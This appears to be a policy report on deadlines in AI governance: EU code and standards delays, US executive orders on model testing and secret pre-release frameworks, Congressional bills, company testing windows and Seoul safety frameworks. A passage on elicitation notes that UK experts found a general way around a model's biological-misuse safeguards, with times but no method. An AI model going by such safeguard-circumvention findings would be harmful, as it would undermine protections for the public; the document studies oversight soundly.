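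The best-known change came in the March draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess to a list of risks for them to consider. Under the final code, these developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

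Critics mostly blamed lobbying for the changes, though some participants also complained about how little time they had to comment, which was about two weeks for the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that the big developers had enjoyed privileged access, including separate workshops with the people writing the code. Haste is a poor explanation for moving discrimination off the compulsory list, since leaving it there would have taken no extra time. Lobbying may explain the move, but so may the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is based on what the most capable models can do, whereas much simpler systems can discriminate. The short schedule may still have made lobbying more effective, because a company with full-time policy staff can answer a draft in two weeks more easily than a small charity can. The companies did not get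 everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the code.

Haste may have made the code's wording less clear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than 15 months after the code, is devoted to interpreting one of its commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report concentrates on the passage it finds most in need of clarification. It supplies a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, which the code's drafters could in principle have used from the start. On the other hand, developers had a text to work with in the meantime, and the Commission could explain it without reopening the whole code.

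### A deadline that everyone expects to move

The expectation of a postponement can't have caused the original delay to the standards. CEN and CENELEC announced the delay months before the Commission proposed moving the date, and in summer 2025 the Commission's representatives were still promising to keep to the timetable. There is also no good evidence that the proposal made the drafters work more slowly. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) predicted that it would not significantly affect their work. They have remained slow since then, but nobody can observe how fast they would have worked if the old date were still in force.

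For eight months, the law required companies to comply by August 2026 while the Commission was trying to give them until December 2027. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Andrews that everyone was "scrambling" to work out which dates would apply. A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money on compliance without the standards that would have made it cheaper, while a competitor that waited lost nothing and saved that money.

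Even well-informed advisers could misjudge the situation. On 13 November 2025, CMS wrote that there was "no firm sign of a broad delay" and sensibly told its clients to prepare. The Commission proposed a broad delay six days later. Those clients may prepare later next time, and if enough of them do, the Commission will again face an industry that isn't ready. Moving a deadline, even for a good reason, is therefore likely to weaken it.

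The EU could have limited this damage by postponing only the duties that depended on missing standards. Instead, it postponed the high-risk duties together, so the duty to run a quality management system will not apply until December 2027, even though its standard is ready. If that duty had applied earlier, companies would have had to write its procedures for handling risk and data before the relevant standards existed. But they would have had a firm date to work towards, and regulators would have learned sooner which parts of the Act cause trouble in practice.

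Companies' confidence in the new date may depend on what the Commission does if the standards are late again. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards don't arrive on time. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that fell short. It made no such commitment for the case in which they delivered nothing. It could still set a date in 2027 for publishing its own specifications for any missing standards. Without such a fallback, companies could make the same case for a delay in 2027 that succeeded in 2026.

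## US executive orders on AI: deadlines of 60 to 270 days

Joe Biden and Donald Trump each signed an executive order telling agencies to produce tests for AI models, with very different deadlines. Biden's Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, gave NIST 270 days for its main guidance on testing. Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a framework for giving the government early access to new models.

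### More than a hundred tasks, all reported on time

Researchers at Stanford University counted 150 separate requirements in Executive Order 14110, most of them with deadlines. At each milestone, the White House announced that agencies had finished everything due so far. After a year, it said they had completed more than 100 actions, all on schedule.

That record is much better than the 47% of statutory deadlines that agencies met in Atherley's data, even though no court could enforce the order's dates. Officials had other reasons to be punctual, since the president had made AI a priority and his staff were tracking the work. Many of the tasks were also easy to complete formally, because an agency could often comply by publishing a plan, asking for comments or proposing a rule.

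The White House was also assessing its own compliance. GAO checked 13 of the requirements, on how agencies manage AI and hire people who understand it, and reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13. This is good independent evidence, but it covers administrative tasks rather than safety tests. The Stanford researchers could not confirm from public documents that all the tasks due in the first 90 days had been completed.

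### What NIST finished in 270 days

The order's deadline for NIST was July 26, 2024. The agency asked the public for ideas in December 2023, published four drafts in April 2024, and released a batch of documents on the day of the deadline.

| NIST document | By July 26, 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guide to the risks of generative AI | Final | No change before the revocation |
| Secure software practices for generative AI | Final | No change before the revocation |
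| Plan for American work on international AI standards | Final | No change before the revocation |
| Report on labelling and detecting AI-made content | Draft | Final in November 2024 |
| Guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models | First draft | Second draft in January 2025 |

The guide to generative AI and the software practices both extended frameworks that NIST had already published, so the drafters were adapting methods they knew. The draft of the generative AI guide suggested more than 400 actions for organisations. NIST cut the list to just over 200 after about five weeks of public comment. The final guide mostly lists things to consider, with much less on how to measure them.

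The misuse guidelines came closest to the hard problem of how a developer should find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, and what to do about it. NIST had only a first draft on the due date, and the White House counted its publication for comment as a completed action. NIST issued a second draft days before Trump took office.

This fits the prediction that deadlines help most when officials already know how to do the job. Publishing a draft is also a sensible response to a deadline that comes too soon, because readers of a draft know that the method may change. If NIST had been required to publish a final version in July 2024, it would probably have published much the same text with more authority than the text deserved.

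The requirement for benchmarks was even looser. NIST had 270 days to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, but it did not have to finish a benchmark by then.

### What outlived the revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo anything that conflicted with his policy.

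NIST's finished documents stayed available. As voluntary guidance, they had never depended on the order for legal force. The new administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST just after the order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The White House budget office replaced its rules on agencies' own use of AI but kept several of their features, including a chief AI officer in each large agency.

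The order's plans for binding rules did worse. It contained two main kinds of regulation, one for AI developers and one for cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. That September, it proposed another requiring developers of models above a compute threshold to report regularly on their training and testing. Neither rule was final when Trump took office.

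Biden gave the department 90 days to propose the cloud rule, and it did so on time, but he set no date for finishing the rule. The end of his term became the effective deadline, and the department missed it. An agency can meet a deadline for an early stage of the work without producing a final rule.

### Sixty days for a classified benchmark

Trump's June 2026 order required less work overall than Biden's but set a much shorter deadline for the hardest part. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned the 60-day tasks on AI models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

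The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

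NIST had 270 days to start work on benchmarks, while the NSA and its partners had 60 days to have a benchmarking process in place. The shorter deadline may have been workable, because the NSA has long experience of breaking into systems and cyber ability is easier to test than many other dangerous abilities: a model either breaks into a practice system or doesn't. A benchmark for biological weapons would have been much harder to build in 60 days. But the focus on cyber ability leaves out other risks. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O’Brien, quotes several researchers, including Theo Bearman, who wanted the test for covered models to include biological, chemical and nuclear risks and the ability to speed up AI research.

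Some of the order's other deadlines would have been difficult to miss because the tasks were so vague. The Secretary of War, for instance, had 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of his department's systems. Other tasks were more concrete. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and repair them.

### How the access window shrank from 90 days to 30

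Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR. That draft would have let the government have a covered model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it, while some people in industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed privately 12 days later allowed up to 30 days.

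BGR treats the change as a political compromise. Sean Cooksey, one of its directors, called it a "minor win" for the technology industry and thought the order was otherwise much the same. Nobody in this account justifies 14, 30 or 90 days by estimating how long the testing takes.

Thirty days is also the maximum under the framework, so a developer that hands over its model for only ten days still complies with the wording. Officials may also want to use that time to have the model find and repair weaknesses in the government's own systems. Unless they have plenty of computing power and staff, this work will compete with testing for both.

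Bearman points out that outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time given. He would prefer longer evaluation periods, but he also asks for evaluators with enough resources and clear expectations about how a company must act on their findings. The last request may matter most, because if a developer can release the model whatever the testers find, sixty more days of testing would produce a better report but not necessarily more safety.

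The window has one advantage over a countdown to public release because it comes before a model goes to trusted partners. While the model still has few users, those partners may find problems that officials missed.

### Officials acted before the framework existed

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the 60-day deadline, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

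On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limit. OpenAI had agreed to it, but had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, although the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The think tank opposes much of what this administration does, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

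These events weaken the argument that a framework must be written quickly because the public has no protection until it is finished. Officials already had a power they could use within days. But the events also strengthen a different argument for haste, because without written criteria, developers could not know in advance what would trigger a shutdown or how to end one. The June decisions may have been sound, but outsiders had no written standard for checking them or for telling whether officials had treated two companies alike.

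The cases also showed that "up to 30 days" is ambiguous. De Mooy notes that the order doesn't say when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it runs out. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

Her proposal would protect developers from an endless review, as American chemical law did before 2016, but a tester with an unclear result on day 30 would have to find legal grounds for a delay or allow the model's release. She partly answers this by letting the review end in a limited delay for more evidence. But officials would need the power to impose that delay on an unwilling developer, which a voluntary framework does not give them.

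### On time and out of sight

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. It did not publish the text, and the document was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know. They could not tell which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

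Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were participating and what legal authority the government relied on. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

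Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and released none. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31, so the drafters appear to have finished a day before the deadline. Another 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already choosing who got access before the rules for doing so were finished.

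The government justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of legal advice and of advice to the president. Finally, it said the lists of partners were protected as commercial secrets because they came from companies' confidential customer lists.

Some of these arguments for secrecy are persuasive. Publishing the cyber benchmark would let developers train models on it, and a list of the attacks the NSA tests for might help an attacker. But these risks are a stronger reason to hide the test questions than to hide which kinds of ability make a model covered, how long a review may last or how a developer can object to the result. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption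 key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The need to protect customers' names also doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing trusted partners are secret. By her account, about 100 organisations had access by early August.

Outsiders can currently assess little about the framework except its date. They can't tell whether the benchmark uses realistic targets, whether testers give each model good tools and enough attempts, or how often a model that passes turns out to be dangerous. The August 3 announcement would have been the same whether the test was good or poor. Outsiders can also only partly confirm that the work was on time, because the official spoke about the framework, and the index doesn't cover the classified benchmark, which Protect Democracy had not asked for.

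By contrast, NIST released its misuse guidelines under Order 14110 as a public draft, so anyone could read them and tell the agency what was wrong with them. Outsiders can also see from the draft that "completed on schedule" overstated what NIST had done. De Mooy writes that in June 2026, days after the new order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which removed another way of comparing the government's tests with anyone else's.

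Secrecy would matter less if someone independent could check the work in private, but under the order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation admits that another assessor would add time. Much of that time could fall outside the 30 days if the centres checked the benchmark itself between reviews instead of repeating the test on each model.

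Courts are unlikely to fill the gap. The order includes the usual disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can use it to challenge the framework for being poor or late. Protect Democracy's lawsuit relies on a different law and concerns only the release of documents. A company facing an export control or another legal order would also have to seek a remedy outside the executive order.

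### A date for hiring auditors

On December 3, 2026, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord between the government and frontier developers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, so these deadlines are targets.

The first deadline is December 31, by which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors. The companies' dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Four weeks may be enough to sign a contract with an auditor. But if the standards come later, the companies will choose auditors before deciding what the auditors should check, and may have to renegotiate the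 work in the new year.

### The timetables before Congress

A statute could give such deadlines legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier models that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

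| Proposal | Who tests | Main control on release | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and a power to block release | Emergency halt orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | No date in Hashim and colleagues' account |
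| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | No date in Hashim and colleagues' account |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The draft would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

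Hashim considers the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. That is a long time in the life of a frontier model, but less than regulators usually need. Even with a century of experience regulating food, the FDA took more than four years to finish food-safety rules that were mostly due in 18 months. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, place them inside companies and help turn a young science into binding standards. If those standards were finished only in the last weeks, companies would have almost no time to prepare, as nearly happened in Europe.

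The emergency power makes the 18-month delay less dangerous, because the Commerce Secretary could stop a model almost immediately while the regulator worked on its tests. But until the new standards were ready, the secretary would have to decide which models to stop without them, much as officials did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The other two bills would create time pressure at different points. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow review would cost the developer money, so reviewers could face the same pressure to approve that the EPA's chemical scientists faced. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the hardest drafting job by setting no binding federal standards, but the verification organisations would still have to decide what counts as a good test.

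## AI companies' tests and safety frameworks produced against a date

None of those bills is law yet, so AI companies still set most of the dates for testing their own models. A developer picks a launch date, and its staff and any outsiders it invites have until then to examine the model. Many developers also promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks by a set date. A safety framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them.

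### How long testers had

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders chose a May launch date for its GPT-4o model. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began, according to the Post's story, republished by the Sun Journal. The team compressed its testing into one week, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). "We basically failed at the process," an anonymous source said, as quoted by The Decoder. OpenAI's spokesman said the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

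OpenAI's own account of its testing, the *GPT-4o System Card*, sounds more reassuring. It describes more than 100 outside red-teamers who worked on the model from early March to late June. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers spent much of that time on unfinished versions, while the team checking for catastrophic risks had to work at the end. The red-teaming also continued for weeks after the May launch, so its last findings came too late to affect the release decision.

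In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they were all summarising the Financial Times's reporting.

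Outside testers have reported having little time to test some models. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, got access to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. METR (2025) thought the model was unlikely to pose large risks, but based that view mainly on its general knowledge of current models. Its tests and the results OpenAI had shared were not enough to rule such risks out. Two months later, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The British and American government institutes also warned that they had limited time and resources for their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, and that they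 might have reached different conclusions with more.

Tests can be short because evaluators have few staff and many models to test, even when there is no company launch date to meet. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent roughly one workday getting the best performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. No launch date was forcing METR to stop, because anyone could already download these models. A longer window would help evaluators only if they had people free to use it.

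### Why a short test can miss an ability

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Testers vary the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, and they may also build software that lets the model work in steps (a scaffold).

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. With 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can try thousands of times will almost certainly succeed, so a tester who concludes from one failure that the model can't carry out the attack would be wrong about the risk.

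Better tools can change a test's results even more. In April 2024, researchers at Meta published a test of whether language models could find and exploit software flaws, and the best model scored 0.05 out of 1 on one set of tasks. Two months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, reran the test with models of the same generation, but gave them a debugger and other tools, room to reason and repeated attempts. The top score on those tasks rose to 1.00, and on a harder set it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Anyone who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated models already on sale.

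The Google team also had the right expertise, so this example doesn't show that time alone raises scores. Once the team had built its tools, it could presumably have tested the next model within days. Time matters most when a model can do something new and nobody has built suitable tools to test it.

Red-teaming may also be getting slower. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. If safeguards keep improving, a week of red-teaming that finds nothing will be weaker evidence that the safeguards hold than it would have been in 2024.

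These errors matter because developers compare test results with thresholds. OpenAI decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" threshold in any of the three categories it tracked. METR measured how well the models worked on their own, which overlaps only partly with OpenAI's categories, so its caveat doesn't prove that decision wrong. But if all the testers are working quickly, they are likely to err in the same direction, because hurried testers are much more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks.

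### Four weeks in the European code

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose models, deals with time more carefully than most rules do. Developers who sign it must give testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix problems, run the tests and analyse the results. The amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that would suit most cases.

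The European code's indicative minimum of four weeks is far more than METR had with GPT-4.5. It is close to the 30 days in the American executive order, but the American figure is a maximum. The code also requires that testers have enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without these, they could do less in the four weeks. They must also elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could.

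Developers generally have to bring in independent evaluators as well, on the same terms. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may use this second exception often because there are so few qualified evaluators.

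Outsiders can check only part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared companies' published test reports with the code's wording. It noted, for example, that Anthropic used flexible limits on how much text Claude Sonnet 4.5 could produce in cyber tests, and reported results from five attempts at some questions on weapons. It is much harder to tell whether testers get their four weeks, because companies don't publish how many working days each team had in any consistent form.

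### Would automation make the window less important?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. This is a reasonable reply, because testers had to invent many of their methods for GPT-4 in 2023, and a developer can rerun an existing test on a new model overnight. Comparing six months with a few days therefore exaggerates how much scrutiny the later models lost. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. A developer can apparently run a broader set of tests in less time.

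But automated tests cover only the dangers somebody anticipated. People also have to read the results, because a software bug or a refusal by the model can look like a lack of ability. The code tells developers to fund this kind of checking. Developers on a short schedule may cut it first, since nobody can tell from the final score that it was left out.

Testing can also continue after release. According to TechCrunch, METR wrote that testing before release is not enough alone to manage the risks. Users find problems that testers missed, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that lets people download the model can't take it back, so the time before release matters much more. METR has also noted that tests before public release don't address the risks of a company using the model internally. Testing a dangerous model by its launch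 date is too late if staff have already been using it for weeks.

Developers can start earlier by testing an unfinished version, but it will differ slightly from the model they release. OpenAI's staff and outside red-teamers ran their most important safety tests of o1 on a "near-final" version, and the company judged that the later changes were small enough for the results to stand. It said so only in an addition to the system card, dated two weeks after the card was published. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, compared archived copies of the card, which suggest that OpenAI actually made the addition in January.

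A fixed testing window probably matters little for a modest update that existing tests cover, but a good deal for a model with new abilities or one that anyone can download. This is a judgement, because nobody has randomly varied testing time across releases. Comparing actual releases could mislead, as comparing quick and slow drug reviews can, because a developer may spend longest on the models that worry it most. A fairer comparison would give two similar teams the same model, one for a week and the other for four weeks, and compare what they found. A developer could do this at little cost, but it would have to be willing to publish the result.

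### The Seoul promise

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the next summit, in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A company that missed the date faced only bad publicity, so the date was a target rather than a hard deadline.

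*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, four months after the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts the number at 12 by March 2025. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories met the deadline. One of the 12 frameworks, from xAI, was only a draft.

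Much of the work appeared in the last days before the summit. Meta's framework came out the week before, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), and xAI's draft appeared at about the same time, according to Asimov's Addendum (12 February 2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 also published frameworks that month. OpenAI relied on its existing framework and promised an updated one later in the year.

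Six signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had still published nothing by the time METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of the documents. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. The deadline probably hurried several companies into publishing, but it had little effect on those willing to put up with criticism.

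Reviewers disagreed about which companies kept the promise. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the original 16, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B− for Anthropic. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for fulfilling its commitment but found worrying omissions in the text. Johnston pointed to some of the escape clauses, such as Meta's promise to take security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

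### Were the last-minute frameworks worse?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed grading. It scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

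The table compares the four early publishers with the six that published in February 2025. It leaves out Naver and Nvidia, whose timing is less clear. The third column shows how many of nine common elements METR found in each framework in March 2025. These elements include capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release.

| Company | Framework first published | Elements present, out of nine | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
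|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By September 2024 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | By September 2024 | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | By September 2024 | 9 | 20% |
| Magic | By September 2024 | 7 | 11% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 8 | 21% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 3 | 8% |

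The four early frameworks average 24.5% and the six hurried February ones 17.5%, but Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap. The other two early publishers average 15.5%, slightly below the February group. Anthropic and OpenAI had also revised their frameworks before Stelling and colleagues scored them, so part of their lead may come from revision rather than an early start. G42, the highest scorer of the February six, had help with its framework from SaferAI, where the graders work.

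METR's count avoids the problem of later revisions because METR made it just after the deadline. G42 and Microsoft had included all nine elements. METR had drawn up its list from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well, and a latecomer could do well by following their outline. Including an element is also much easier than committing to anything specific. Microsoft's framework had all nine elements but scored 18%. This fits the theory of deadlines, which predicts that hurrying harms substance more than formal completeness. But Google DeepMind's framework shows the same pattern, and it was not written in a last-minute rush.

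Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The twelve companies fell furthest short of the best existing practices on risk governance, where the median score was 20% and those practices would have earned 75%. Stelling and colleagues note that banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits. A company could have copied these in the nearly nine months between Seoul and Paris, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the best existing practices would have earned only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knew how to do this well, and more time before February 2025 would probably not have fixed that.

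These scores are limited because the graders took each document at face value and checked whether it described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could earn points for a threshold that was far too high, and one with careful staff but a vague document would score badly.

### Did later versions improve?

A hurried first version matters less if the company later fixes it. METR counted the same nine elements again in December 2025 for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the total across the twelve frameworks had risen from 84 to 89. Most of that rise is probably not real improvement. METR lists later revisions by only four companies, and several of the added elements belong to companies with no listed revision, so METR may have read the same text more generously. Of the six companies that published in February, only xAI appears to have revised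 its framework.

xAI's revision of its draft framework improved some parts and weakened others. METR credited the August 2025 version with two elements that the draft had lacked, on accountability and on halting a release, but no longer credited it with one on how often to run tests. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had weakened several promises. The draft had committed xAI to outside red-teaming of its safeguards, whereas the final version said only that the company "may" give outside teams fuller copies of its publications. The final version also dropped specific thresholds, after xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in cyber tests.

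*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported on 16 April 2025 that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI first used the new framework for o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same day. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, though it published a long explanation. Such explanations help outsiders tell whether a company dropped a promise because it learned something or because the promise was inconvenient.

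By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The best overall grade in that summer's index was Anthropic's C+. A deadline can lead a company to publish a promise, but the Seoul commitments had nothing comparable to stop it from withdrawing that promise later.

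Outsiders also find it hard to tell which promises companies are keeping. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey answers. Yet xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. The fines give developers a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make the next version of their frameworks vaguer.

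## How early AI thresholds and test methods become fixed, and how rules can be kept open to revision

AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks at any time, including to weaken them. By contrast, a figure or test that officials chose in a hurry and put into law may stay in force until a legislature finds time to change it. The clearest AI example is the stopgap threshold in President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110.

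### A stopgap that spread

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of the most powerful models, which left little time to decide which models those were. It told the department to write a technical definition and update it regularly. Until the department wrote one, the requirement would apply to models above a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training) of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

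No publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations by then. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the day, at about a fifth of that. The department kept the figure in its unfinished reporting rule of September 2024. It used the figure again in its January 2025 export controls on AI models, but announced four months later that it would withdraw those controls.

By then state lawmakers had also taken up the number. SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according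 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union chose a lower figure, 10²⁵, for the AI Act's strictest duties on general-purpose models.

Copying the number made sense for each legislature, since companies already knew it and one definition is cheaper to follow than several. But as more laws share the number, changing it in only one of them causes more trouble. Paul David described the same process in technical standards.

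### What 10²⁶ counts

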